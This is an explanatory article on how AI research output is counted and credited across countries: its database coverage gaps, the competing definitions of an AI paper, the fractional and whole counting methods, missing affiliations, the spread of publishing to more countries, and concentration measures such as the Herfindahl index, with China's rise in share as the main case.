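# The spread of AI research across countries, its concentration in a few, and what this means for medical AI

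## What counts as an AI paper and which country gets the credit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines able to perceive, learn, reason and act. Researchers publish AI work in journals, at conferences and as preprints, which are papers posted online before or without formal review. At the start of the 1990s, the United States produced far more of this work than any other country. Authors in most countries now contribute, but a few countries, led by China and the United States, still account for a large share of it.

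The distribution of AI research across countries may matter a good deal in medicine. Medical AI is the use of AI methods in medical research, diagnosis, treatment or the running of health services. Many of its models are trained on patients' records and scans, and the people who build a model choose which illness it addresses and, often, which hospital its data come from.

Geographic diffusion is growth in the number of countries that publish AI research. Concentration is the share of output held by the few largest producers, however many countries take part. Both can rise at once. Suppose ten countries publish ten papers each, so any two of them hold 20% of the total. Some years later, a hundred countries publish. Two of them produce 2,550 papers each, and the other ninety-eight produce 50 each. Ten times as many countries now take part, and all the original ones publish more than they did,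 but the top two hold 51% of the total.

Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, found authors from 195 countries and territories in AI journal articles published from 1991 to early 2020, but ten countries contributed to more than 70% of those articles. Any such figure depends on which database the analyst used, what they counted as an AI paper, how they assigned credit for papers with authors in several countries, and how they treated papers with no country on record. Each of these choices can change a country's share by a lot.

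### The databases and the languages they miss

A bibliographic database is a catalogue of scholarly works that lists each work's title, authors, the institutions the authors give and usually an abstract. Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, and Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, have been the standard ones for decades. Both charge for access and select the journals they cover, which keeps their records fairly clean. However, *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that they favour Western and English-language publications and established journals, and often leave out preprints and conference papers.

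That last omission matters more in AI than in most fields. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024. About 124,000 appeared in journals, about 62,000 at conferences and a similar number on preprint servers. A count of journal articles alone, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, would therefore leave out roughly half of the publications.

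OpenAlex, which the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022, is free and covers far more. It continues a discontinued Microsoft catalogue and adds records from Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit the details of new papers, and from many smaller sources. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Web of Science for 2000 to 2020. According to each database's language labels, English papers made up more than 96% of Web of Science and 75% of OpenAlex. The share of Korean papers was 60 times as large in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, and the share of Japanese papers was 31 times as large.

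The language labels are unreliable, though. OpenAlex detects a paper's language from its abstract, or from its title if there is no abstract, and many papers in other languages have English abstracts. Céspedes and colleagues had 14 people look for the full texts of 6,836 articles and check their language. They estimate that 14.7% of papers have the wrong label, and that OpenAlex labels about 5.5 million Chinese-language papers as English. A count that keeps only the papers OpenAlex labels as English, as the AI Index does, may therefore include some Chinese-language work and exclude the rest.

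Coverage can also change from year to year, which is a bigger problem for measuring trends. In OpenAlex, China's output across all fields rises to match that of the United States in 2011, then falls steeply to a low in 2016, while Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. Zheng and colleagues traced the difference to papers from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database. These made up some 60% to 70% of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 but almost none by 2016, and the peak disappears without them. The researchers also tested whether OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China and later corrected the mistake. They checked the 50 largest institutions with papers in 2011 and none in 2016, and all were in China. OpenAlex had also labelled the CNKI papers in their sample as English, though 99%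 were in Chinese.

This artefact may have affected published research on AI. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex data and puts China's share of AI papers at 28.7% in 2010, 17.0% in 2015 and 20.6% in 2020. Hung finds a statistical break in the Chinese series at 2012 and links it to the breakthrough in deep learning and to Chinese investment. The loss of the CNKI papers fits the dip at least as well. Only rerunning the analysis without those papers would show which explanation is right, and until then the fall between 2010 and 2015 deserves little weight.

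The usual catalogue for medicine is PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine. It covers the biomedical literature, so it includes medical AI papers in medical journals but misses much of what appears at computer-science conferences. *No shortcuts to research information citizenship*, a blog post from Digital Science, a company that sells research databases, notes that PubMed holds authors' affiliations where Crossref often lacks them, though for a relatively small part of the literature. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) sampled about two million articles from PubMed Central, the related full-text archive, and found that OpenAlex lacked an institution for only 2.8% of their first authors. Country counts of medical papers may therefore be more reliable than country counts of AI papers in general.

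The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, merges several catalogues, including OpenAlex, into a single corpus of more than 280 million articles. Its data arm, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), publishes figures on AI drawn from this corpus. ETO's *Documentation* explains that software tags a paper as AI only if it has a title or abstract in English and dates from 2010 or later. It also warns that the corpus lacks many Chinese journals. Earlier versions covered them better, but organisations outside China have lost access to the data, which ETO attributes to Chinese policies. These gaps also affect work that uses CSET's counts, such as Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026), which repeats the warning about language.

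These databases don't show how many AI papers they are missing. It is clearer that they undercount papers from countries whose researchers write partly in their own language, the largest of which is China.

### Where AI ends

After choosing a database, the analyst has to decide which of its records are about AI. There is no agreed definition, and the choice greatly affects the results. Liu and colleagues applied four definitions to the same part of Web of Science, covering journal articles from 2010 to 28 May 2020.

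| Definition | Articles found |
| --- | --- |
| The phrase "artificial intelligence" and nothing else | 13,310 |
| A keyword list that an earlier team grew from 23 core papers | 57,993 |
| Liu and colleagues' keywords, plus the database's own AI subject category | 337,174 |
| The keyword list of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 532,314 |

The largest set is 40 times the size of the smallest. The sets also overlap only partly. The set of 57,993 articles includes fewer than a third of the 13,310 that use the phrase "artificial intelligence". WIPO's set is 58% larger than the one Liu and colleagues prefer, and more than half of it is not in theirs.

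Much of that excess comes from three terms that WIPO counts as AI and Liu and colleagues do not: "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic". They brought in 195,477 articles. Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient survives, and epidemiologists used it long before anyone called it machine learning. The largest groups among these articles were in public health and medicine, and a manual check found very few that had to do with AI. A definition that includes logistic regression therefore counts much ordinary clinical research as AI research, which would raise the total for any country with a large medical literature.

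Liu and colleagues built their own list with a measure they call the hit ratio. They began with a core search of ten terms, among them "neural net", "machine learning", "expert system" and "deep learning". Call the articles it finds *A*. They then took 204 further candidate terms and searched for each one separately. Call the articles that a candidate finds *B*. The hit ratio is the part of *B* that the core search had already caught:

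hit ratio = (articles in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (articles in *B*)

Candidate terms that scored 70% or more went directly into the final search, and those that scored 30% or less were dropped. For terms in between, the authors read the abstracts of 25 articles that the term had found and the core search had not, and kept the term if more than half were about AI. "Long short-term memory", a type of neural network, scored 91% and was included. "Multiple kernel learning" scored only 37%, but all 25 sampled abstracts were about AI, so it was included. "Adaptive learning" scored 40% but was dropped because only 12 of its 25 abstracts were about AI.

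The obvious search term, "AI", works very badly. It found 17,949 articles, of which the core search had caught only 3,119, a hit ratio of 17.4%. Biologists and doctors also use the abbreviation for artificial insemination, avian influenza, adequate intake (in nutrition) and aromatase inhibitors (drugs against breast cancer). Liu and colleagues found more than 10,500 publications in which "AI" appears together with "artificial insemination", so a search of the medical literature for "AI" would return many papers on cattle breeding.

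The hit ratio underrates branches of AI that have their own vocabulary, because it favours terms that appear alongside the ten core terms. "Computer vision" scored only 28.7% and was left out, though it is one of the largest topics in the field by AI Index figures. Other terms or the subject category will still have captured many computer-vision papers. The list also dates from 2020 and has no entry for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Liu and colleagues expect such gaps and invite others to add terms. They also acknowledge that the 30% and 70% thresholds are a matter of judgement.

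Later counts mostly use software or an existing classification to decide which papers are about AI. The AI Index runs a classifier that matches titles and abstracts against a map of computer-science topics. CSET trained its models on the subject tags that authors give their preprints on arXiv, a large preprint server. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *AI articles, by selected country* relies mainly on the subject class that Scopus gives each journal, and uses an algorithm to sort papers in multidisciplinary journals. Under such a rule, a paper on reading chest X-rays with a neural network would probably count as AI in a computing journal and as medicine in a radiology journal.

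Liu and colleagues compared the four definitions by size and overlap but calculated country totals only for their own, so their comparison doesn't show how much the choice of definition changes countries' standing. If every country had the same mix of topics, the definition would change the totals but not the shares. That seems unlikely.

### Dividing a paper among countries

A paper is credited to its affiliation country, the country of the institution that an author lists, which may differ from the country the author comes from. For example, a paper by a Nigerian researcher at a Canadian university adds to Canada's count.

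A paper might have three authors, with the first two working in the United States and the last in China. Analysts have several ways to decide how much credit each country gets.

| Method | United States | China | Total credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Lead-author counting, last-named author | 0 | 1 | 1 |

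Whole counting gives one full credit to every country with at least one author on the paper. The AI Index, CSET and the US statistics agency all count this way. Fractional counting splits a single credit, either by author, as in the data Hung used, or evenly by country. Lead-author counting gives the full credit to the lead author's country. In medicine the lead is usually the last-named author, by custom the senior researcher who directed the work. An analyst who treated the first-named author as the lead would credit the same paper to the United States.

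So the United States gets anything from no credit to a full paper for the same piece of work, depending on the counting method, and none of these results is a mistake. Whole counting suits the question of how many countries take part, since a country is counted if it has even one author on a paper. It is awkward for measuring concentration, because the credits add up to more than the number of papers, and a country's share can mean its share of papers or its share of credits. In the example, China takes part in 100% of the papers and holds 50% of the credits. The AI Index's shares for 2024 sum to 100% when the unknowns are included, so they are evidently shares of credits.

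Whole counting also benefits countries that write many papers with foreign co-authors. Liu and colleagues counted about 32,800 AI articles with British authors and 21,500 with Indian ones, a lead of 11,300 for Britain. But 58% of the British articles had a foreign co-author, compared with 23% of the Indian ones. If each of those joint articles counted as half a credit, Britain would have about 23,300 and India 19,000, and the lead would shrink to 4,300. The half credit is a simplification, because some of these papers involve three or more countries, but the effect is large enough to matter when comparing league tables.

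In some cases, none of the methods works. Hung mentions researchers who hold posts in two countries at once, for instance in China and the United States. Which country gets the credit depends on how the database recorded their affiliation, and the database may not record such affiliations consistently.

### Papers with no known country

All of these methods need a country for each author, which is often missing. OpenAlex collects the text in which authors state where they work from Crossref, PubMed, publishers' websites and elsewhere. OpenAlex's *Institutions and Raw Affiliation String Parsing* describes how an algorithm then matches this text to an institution in a registry of research organisations. The institution's country is then used for the author. If the text is missing or the algorithm can't match it, the author may have no country. According to the AI Index, some affiliations are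 instead inferred from an author's most recent publications, and these may be wrong if the author has moved.

*Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), a study of how the war in Ukraine has affected research, examined 187 million OpenAlex works from 2000 to 2023. In each year from 2000 to 2005, between 60% and 64% of them had no country recorded. Data is also missing for well-documented countries. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined papers that Scopus credited to a German institution and OpenAlex did not, and found that missing affiliations were a prominent cause of the discrepancy.

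In the AI Index 2026, credits with no known country make up 39.3% of the total for 2024, more than twice China's share. China has 17.8% and the United States 7.3%. These look like small numbers for the countries that lead the field, and they are small because the unknowns sit in the denominator. Taking them out is simple. With the figures to two decimals, the known credits are

100 − 39.25 = 60.75% of the total,

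and the shares of the known credits are

China: 17.76 ÷ 60.75 = 29.2%

United States: 7.29 ÷ 60.75 = 12.0%

Every country's share grows by the same factor, about 1.65, so the order of countries does not change and China's share is still 2.4 times that of the United States.

The calculation assumes that the unknown credits have the same mix of countries as the known ones, so it puts China's share at 29.2% in both groups and overall. If China's share of the unknown credits is *p*, its share of all credits is 17.76% + 39.25% × *p*. That would be 25.6% if *p* were 20%, and 33.5% if *p* were 40%. Without an assumption about *p*, China's share of all credits could be anywhere from 17.8% to 57%.

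The gaps in affiliation data probably don't fall evenly. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million articles from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 edition of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 had an institution listed, compared with 61% of articles from 2025. The decline began with articles from 2024, the year of the AI Index figures, and Elsevier's journals accounted for most of it. In the November edition, only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution listed, while coverage of Wiley's journals held steady. Jahn suspects that the main cause is publishers not passing affiliations on to Crossref, and that technical faults at OpenAlex add to the losses.

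A paper's chance of having no country recorded therefore depends on its publisher. This would distort national shares if authors in some countries favour Elsevier more than others do, which Jahn did not examine. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) reports a hand check of 30 African publications that appear in OpenAlex but not in its commercial rivals; 80% had no institution assigned. The sample is small, but these are the papers that a broader database should add to the count. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found Chinese institutions markedly underrepresented in OpenAlex because of missing data. If that is still true, 29% is too low for China, and the corrected figures for countries with better records are too high.

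A growing share of papers with no known country also distorts trends. The AI Index reports that the American share of publications fell by three percentage points in 2024, and that the unknown share jumped in the same year, probably because of changes in the metadata. Some of the American decline may therefore come from American papers whose affiliations are missing from the data. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) announced a repair that restored institutions to about 20 million works, so later editions of the AI Index may show different trends.

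Hung's figures come from the same database and allow a rough check on the correction. They put China's share of AI papers in 2024 at 33.1%, almost double the AI Index's 17.8%. Hung's shares add up to 100% across countries, so they already exclude papers with no known country. Correcting the AI Index's figure to 29.2% narrows the gap between the two sources from 15 points to 4. Differences in the definition of AI and the AI Index's restriction to English may explain some of the remaining gap. The counting method probably does too. Hung's data divide the credit for each paper among its authors, which favours China over the United States because a smaller share of Chinese AI articles have foreign co-authors (31%, against 41% of American ones, according to Liu and colleagues).

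## How AI research spread to more countries since the 1990s

Four studies used Web of Science to count the countries that publish AI research, including any country with at least one paper. Liu and colleagues found the 195 countries and territories mentioned above. *Global Research on Artificial Intelligence from 1990–2014* (2016) reports 122. Ho and Wang found 119 in *A bibliometric analysis of artificial intelligence publications from 1991 to 2018* (2020), and Pernici, Stancu and Marinescu found about 200 in *A Half-Century of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

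| Study | Years | What it searched for | Papers | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Global Research on Artificial Intelligence from 1990–2014* | 1990–2014 | "Artificial intelligence", in journals and conference proceedings | 20,715 | 122 |
| Ho and Wang | 1991–2018 | "Artificial intelligence", in journals | 13,251 | 119 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1991–May 2020 | A long keyword list and a subject category, in journals | 464,373 | 195 |
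| Pernici and colleagues | 1975–2024 | "Artificial intelligence", in all kinds of publication | Almost 220,000 | About 200 |

The difference between 122 countries in the study ending in 2014 and about 200 in the one ending in 2024 doesn't reliably measure the spread of AI research, because counts vary widely even between studies of similar periods. Ho and Wang covered nearly the same years as Liu and colleagues but found 76 fewer countries, probably mainly because Liu and colleagues collected 35 times as many articles. A larger collection includes more of the countries that publish very little.

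The fairest comparison is of Ho and Wang with Pernici and colleagues, because both teams searched for the same phrase. More than half of the records Pernici and colleagues found date from 2022 to 2024, after Ho and Wang's period, so some of the extra 80 or so countries probably published their first AI papers recently. But Pernici and colleagues also searched more kinds of publication and accepted papers where the phrase appears only among keywords that the database generates from the titles of cited works. Ho and Wang excluded those papers. The two totals therefore don't show how much of the difference is new research.

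None of the four studies counts the countries that published AI research in any single year, such as 1991, 2000 or 2010. Other sources start too late to cover the early years. The CSET country figures republished in Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) run from 2015 to 2023. The figures that *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) uses from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, begin in 2010. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used about two million AI papers from OpenAlex to build a separate network of countries for each year from 1990 to 2021. Counting the countries in each network would give the missing numbers, but their subject is the ties between countries.

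Such a series would also have a ceiling. The United Nations has 193 members, so a count that has reached 195 or 200 countries and territories can hardly rise further, even if the newcomers do much more research.

### How much the threshold matters

One paper in three decades is a very low threshold for counting a country as taking part in AI research. Ho and Wang report enough detail to show how the number of countries changes with a higher one.

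| Threshold, 1991–2018 | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| At least one article with an author in the country | 119 |
| At least one article with no foreign co-author | 86 |
| At least 100 articles | At most 31 |

The last row follows from Egypt's position. Egypt had 88 articles and ranked 32nd, so no more than 31 countries can have reached 100. And 100 articles over 28 years is fewer than four a year. The same data therefore support the statement that 119 countries do AI research and the statement that about 30 do a noticeable amount of it. (The figure of 31 belongs to a narrow search for one phrase. In the much larger collection of Liu and colleagues, many more countries would pass 100 articles, and passing would mean less.)

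*Global Research on Artificial Intelligence from 1990–2014* ranks the 20 largest producers of AI research by articles per million people. The United States published the most articles of any country but ranks 17th, while Greece ranks first and India last. Articles per person are a reasonable measure of how common AI research is in a society, but a poor measure of whether a country has entered the field. A country of 400,000 people with four papers has 10 per million, while a country of 200 million with 400 papers has 2 per million, yet only the second is likely to have a working research community. Small countries' figures also vary sharply from year to year, since one large international project can multiply them for a year. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* therefore averages over several years before dividing by population.

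### Countries that appear without new research

Some of the increase in any count of countries comes from factors other than new research groups, such as courtesy co-authorship, where a paper lists someone who contributed little to it. In Ho and Wang's data, 33 of the 119 countries appear only on papers with foreign co-authors. Some of these papers may list a co-author as a courtesy, and others may rest on serious work by a lone specialist with colleagues abroad, but bibliographic records don't show which. The safer figure for independent research is the 86 countries with at least one article without foreign co-authors, and 119 is the upper limit.

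Borders also changed, as the Soviet Union broke up into 15 states, Yugoslavia into at least six and Czechoslovakia into two. Using the country names printed on papers could therefore add 20 countries to the count after 1991, even with no new researchers. Ho and Wang dealt with this by checking the old addresses and assigning each paper to a present-day country, for example moving papers from the USSR to Russia, Ukraine or Kazakhstan. Their headings still include both Serbia and "Serbia and Montenegro", a union that ended in 2006, so they may have counted Serbia twice.

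Studies also differ in how they count territories. Ho and Wang put French Polynesia under France. Liu and colleagues include Hong Kong and Macau in China, whereas *Global Research on Artificial Intelligence from 1990–2014* counts Hong Kong separately. These choices change a total by a few countries, which is a large difference when judging whether it grew from 119 to 122.

Database growth is harder to account for. Web of Science has added journals over the years, so a country may seem to enter AI research when the database begins to index a journal its researchers already published in. One check is to look at AI's share of all publications, because database growth alone would leave that share unchanged. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, did this with 137 million works in The Lens, a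 free database. AI's share stayed below 1% until 1995, then reached 3% in 2017 and 5.3% in 2021. Database growth therefore doesn't explain the rise in AI research, at least worldwide.

That growth is enough to bring in new countries by itself. Take a country whose researchers publish 60 papers a year in all fields, and suppose each paper has the same chance of being about AI as a paper anywhere else. The chance that the country publishes at least one AI paper in a given year is then

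with a world share of 1%: 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

with a world share of 5.3%: 1 − 0.947⁶⁰ ≈ 96%

The country used to produce AI research occasionally and now does so almost continuously, although its research system is no bigger and its position relative to other countries has not improved. The four totals are not adjusted for this.

### The order in which countries became large producers

The sources show when countries began to publish AI papers in quantity, but not when each country published its first. The United States was by far the largest producer in the 1990s, and its share of journal articles in Liu and colleagues' data rose to about a third by the end of the decade. Britain's share peaked at nearly 11% in the early 2000s. Canada and the larger countries of western Europe were also among the main producers over the whole period.

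AI research grew next in East Asia. China passed Britain in number of articles in 2003 and the United States in 2011. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), which used Scopus, also shows China's rise, from 10% of the world's AI papers in 2000 to 28% in 2018. South Korea's output grew almost sixfold between 2013 and 2022, according to *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023).

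India, Iran, Turkey and the Gulf followed at different times. Iran's share of world output peaked in 2013 and then fell. *Global Research on Artificial Intelligence from 1990–2014* maps a cluster of authors in Turkey by 2014. India's rise was later and larger. In *Research on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for Digital Science, Draux found that India's annual output grew in about a decade from under 4,000 papers to over 17,000 in 2023, overtaking Britain's. Pernici and colleagues list Saudi Arabia among the 13 countries with more than 5,000 publications by 2024. Over half of all their records come from the last three years, so much of the Saudi total is probably recent too.

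Most African countries started publishing AI research late and still publish little. Egypt published the most in Ho and Wang's data, with 88 articles over 28 years, and *A Bibliographic Study on Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) also found few African papers in leading AI journals. Gallo and colleagues use a broader definition and count far more papers, including 352 internationally co-authored ones for Tunisia in 2021 alone. Because the Egyptian and Tunisian figures come from different databases and definitions, the difference between them is almost no evidence of growth. Missing affiliations can also remove a country with only two or three papers from the count entirely.

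### How a country enters

A plausible route into the field has four steps, and each one affects the counts differently.

1. A student goes abroad for a doctorate. The resulting papers count for the host country.
2. The graduate takes a post at home and writes a paper with the former supervisor. Whole counting now credits the home country with its first AI paper. Lead-author counting may still give it nothing.
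3. The graduate and some local colleagues publish without a foreign co-author.
4. The group trains its own doctoral students, and output stops depending on one or two people.

The studies above count papers and don't follow careers, so they show only parts of this route. The 33 countries with only joint papers appear to be at the second step, and the 86 with articles of their own have reached at least the third.

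Tunisia has a strong tie to France in AI research. In 2021 it published 52 AI papers with France, almost 15% of its internationally co-authored papers. Italy published 198 with France, but these made up only 5% of its international total. Tunisia had published its first AI paper long before 2021, so these figures can't show whether French partners helped it enter the field.

Iran is better evidence for the later steps. Liu and colleagues count 18,200 Iranian articles, about 70% of which have no foreign co-author. In Ho and Wang's data, Iran's Islamic Azad University was one of the three most productive institutions in the world. The share of Iran's articles that were among the most-cited tenth worldwide rose from 4.0% for 2000 to 2004 to 11.7% for 2015 to 2019. The world average is 10%.

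All this is consistent with Iran training its own researchers, but political isolation could also limit the number of foreign co-authors. Iran's most frequent partners were the United States and Canada, perhaps because Iranians who studied there kept their contacts, though only a study of individual careers could confirm that.

### Whether deep learning and free software lowered the barrier

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, grew rapidly after a 2012 paper on image recognition. Researchers could soon read much of the new work as free preprints and build on it with free software, which plausibly helped more countries take part. Hajkowicz and colleagues say free tools such as scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch are one reason for the recent growth in AI publishing, but they don't test this claim.

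Deep learning and its software can't have caused the rise of China or Iran in AI research, though they may well have helped countries that came later. China overtook the United States in 2011, before the image-recognition paper, and Iran's share peaked in 2013, two years before Google released TensorFlow.

*Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) comes closest to testing whether deep learning fits a theory about how new technologies spread. According to the theory, nobody knows at first which designs will succeed, so newcomers have a chance. Once a standard design emerges, scale matters more and activity concentrates in a few places. If deep learning followed this pattern, the leading countries' share of research should fall and then recover.

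The researchers took about 134,000 computer-science and machine-learning papers from arXiv, matched them to a second database to find the authors' institutions, and located those institutions on a map. An algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together picked out about 15,000 papers on deep learning. For each country they then calculated its specialisation:

specialisation = (deep learning's share of the country's papers) ÷ (deep learning's share of all papers)

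A country's score is the share of its papers that are about deep learning divided by the worldwide share, so a country with 22%, against 11% worldwide, scores 2. To keep out weak papers, the analysis included only those with more citations than the median for their year.

As predicted, the top ten countries' share of these deep-learning papers fell suddenly around 2012 and then rose again. Singapore and South Korea became more specialised, while most European countries in the comparison became less so. China was the most specialised, as it had already been before 2012.

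However, the same dip and recovery appears across all of arXiv's computer-science papers, so the cause was probably not specific to deep learning. Klinger and colleagues suggest that more countries may have begun to use arXiv, or that open resources like it made it easier to take part in computer science. They leave both ideas for later work. If the first is right, the pattern would be an artefact, since researchers who start posting their papers on arXiv may have been publishing elsewhere for years. Deep learning was also more concentrated than computer science overall throughout the period, which would be unexpected if the technique had made the field easier to enter.

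The study is also limited as a test of whether new countries have entered AI research. The top ten's share can fall because the countries ranked 11th to 20th are growing, even if there are no newcomers. Specialisation scores are unreliable for countries with few papers, so the analysis concentrates on the larger producers and leaves out most of the countries that might have been entering.

Klinger and colleagues also studied which of 451 regions within countries became specialised in deep learning after 2012. Regions that had specialised in it earlier tended to remain so. Related research helped mainly where technology companies were also nearby. Chinese regions scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar regions elsewhere. The model explains only about 17% of the variation between regions, and the researchers list skills, data, infrastructure and government policy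 among the factors it omits. They warned in 2018 that the chance for new entrants might be closing, but India has since overtaken Britain in number of papers, so by that measure it had not closed for everyone.

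## Which countries lead and how to measure concentration

Counting the countries that publish AI research gives a country with one paper the same weight as a country with fifty thousand. To measure concentration, analysts instead combine each country's share of all AI papers into a single number.

The simplest such number is the top-two share, the combined share of the two largest producers. With the shares written as fractions and ranked from the largest down, it is

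top-two share = s₁ + s₂

This is easy to read, but it hides a lot. A country with 50% and another with 10% give the same result as two countries with 30% each. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market, takes in every country:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes the large shares count for more. A country with 40% of the papers adds 0.16 to the index, and a country with 4% adds only 0.0016. The index is 1 if one country publishes everything and 1/*n* if *n* countries publish equal amounts, so its inverse has a natural meaning:

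effective number of countries = 1 ÷ H

An effective number of 5 means output is as concentrated as if five countries each published a fifth of it. In the following example, concentration rises even though new countries enter the field.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of countries | 3 | 10 |
| Shares | 40%, 30%, 30% | 60%, 20% and eight times 2.5% |
| Top-two share | 70% | 80% |
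| Herfindahl index | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.005 = 0.405 |
| Effective number of countries | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The eight small countries together publish a fifth of the papers but add only 0.005 to the concentration index. The index therefore barely changes when new countries start publishing, so the number of countries should be reported alongside it.

The index, H, always lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself. If the biggest producer has 50%, H is between 0.25 and 0.5, however the other countries divide the rest. This range is useful when a source gives the leader's share and little else.

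### How China came to lead

In 2000, Europe and the United States were well ahead. By Hung's count, the 27 present members of the European Union published 29.5% of the world's AI papers that year and the United States 27.6%. Japan had 8.9%, Britain 8.0% and China 4.9%. In 2025, China had 35.9%, the EU 12.4%, the United States 12.0% and India 9.8%, up from 1.1%. (The 2025 figures are provisional, because databases take months to index a year's papers.)

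The American and European declines are in share. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) found that between 2014 and 2019 the yearly output of peer-reviewed AI papers doubled in the EU, grew 2.75-fold in the United States and grew 3.5-fold in China.

When China overtook the United States depends heavily on what is counted. The 2021 edition took its journal and conference figures from Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued catalogue whose successor is OpenAlex.

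| Measure | Database | When China passed the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal articles | Microsoft Academic Graph | Briefly in 2004, then again in 2017 |
| All AI papers, credit divided among authors | OpenAlex | 2005–06, level again in 2016–17, well ahead since 2020 |
| Journal articles | Web of Science | 2011 |
| Conference papers | Microsoft Academic Graph | 2019 |
| Citations of journal articles | Microsoft Academic Graph | 2020 |
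| Citations of conference papers | Microsoft Academic Graph | Not by 2020 |
| The 100 most-cited papers of the year | OpenAlex | Not by 2024 |

The 2005–06 date for China taking the lead is the least reliable. OpenAlex held a great many papers from CNKI, the Chinese database, for those years, and China's lead disappeared at about the same time as those papers. China's brief lead in 2004 may have a similar cause, since the data come from OpenAlex's predecessor, but nobody seems to have checked. For journal articles, 2011 is the most reliable date because China's output in Web of Science grew steadily.

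China moved ahead later at conferences, where much of the most important AI work appears, and later still in citations. In 2020 it had 20.7% of the citations of AI journal articles, just above the United States' 19.8%, but only 11.8% of the citations of conference papers, compared with 40.1% for the United States. The United States therefore looks about as influential as China that year if only journals are counted, but more than three times as influential if only conferences are.

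The EU led in peer-reviewed papers until China passed it in 2017, according to the 2021 edition, which used Scopus for that comparison.

### The latest figures

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter of the AI Index that covers publications, ranks China first in papers, citations and patents, and the United States first in top-cited papers and models. The model counts in the table come from a later revision of the same report.

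| Measure | China | United States | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% |
| Citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | Europe 19.5% |
| The 100 most-cited papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | Hong Kong 15, Australia 14 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | Europe 3.0%, India 0.4% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 | South Korea 8 |

The percentages for papers look low because 39% of the credits have no known country.

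India's share of papers is slightly larger than the United States', at 7.55% against 7.29%. In 2023 the gap was even smaller, at 9.22% against 9.20%. Hung's figures show the United States ahead in 2025, with 12.0% against India's 9.8%. The counting method can't explain this disagreement, because dividing papers among their authors should lower the share of the United States, which has more foreign co-authors. It is safer to treat the two countries as roughly level in number of papers.

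#### Citations

China's papers appear to be cited more than average in 2024, because its share of citations is larger than its share of papers, but this impression comes from papers with no known country. Those papers attract few citations, so including them lowers every country's share of papers much more than its share of citations. In 2023 they made up 20.65% of papers but only 7.54% of citations, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Excluding them from both totals changes the comparison.

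| 2023, known countries only | Share of papers | Share of citations | Citations ÷ papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 29.2% | 24.4% | 0.84 |
| Europe | 19.2% | 22.6% | 1.18 |
| United States | 11.6% | 14.1% | 1.22 |
| India | 11.6% | 6.6% | 0.57 |

On these figures, Chinese papers received on average about 16% fewer citations than the overall average, and American papers about 20% more. India and the United States published almost the same number of papers, but the American papers received more than twice as many citations.

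Hung comes to the opposite conclusion. He finds that China had about 48% of the world's high-impact AI papers in 2025, well above its share of all AI papers, and that it passed the United States in citations per paper around 2018 or 2019. The finding on citations per paper is hard to accept as it stands. The American average falls from about 70 citations for papers from 2000 to about 15 for papers from 2025, roughly as expected, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. The Chinese average instead rises to about 38 for the newest papers, which had been out for a year or so at most, so the rise may reflect something other than influence.

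Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) presents an analysis by the company's chief executive, Daniel Hook, that also puts China far ahead. It draws on the company's Dimensions database. According to the trade publication GovConExec, Hook credits China with more than 40% of global "citation attention". Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) gives his finding on volume in its title. Hook counts about 60,000 AI publications in 2024, less than a quarter of the AI Index's 258,000, so he must be using a much narrower definition or a different selection of papers.

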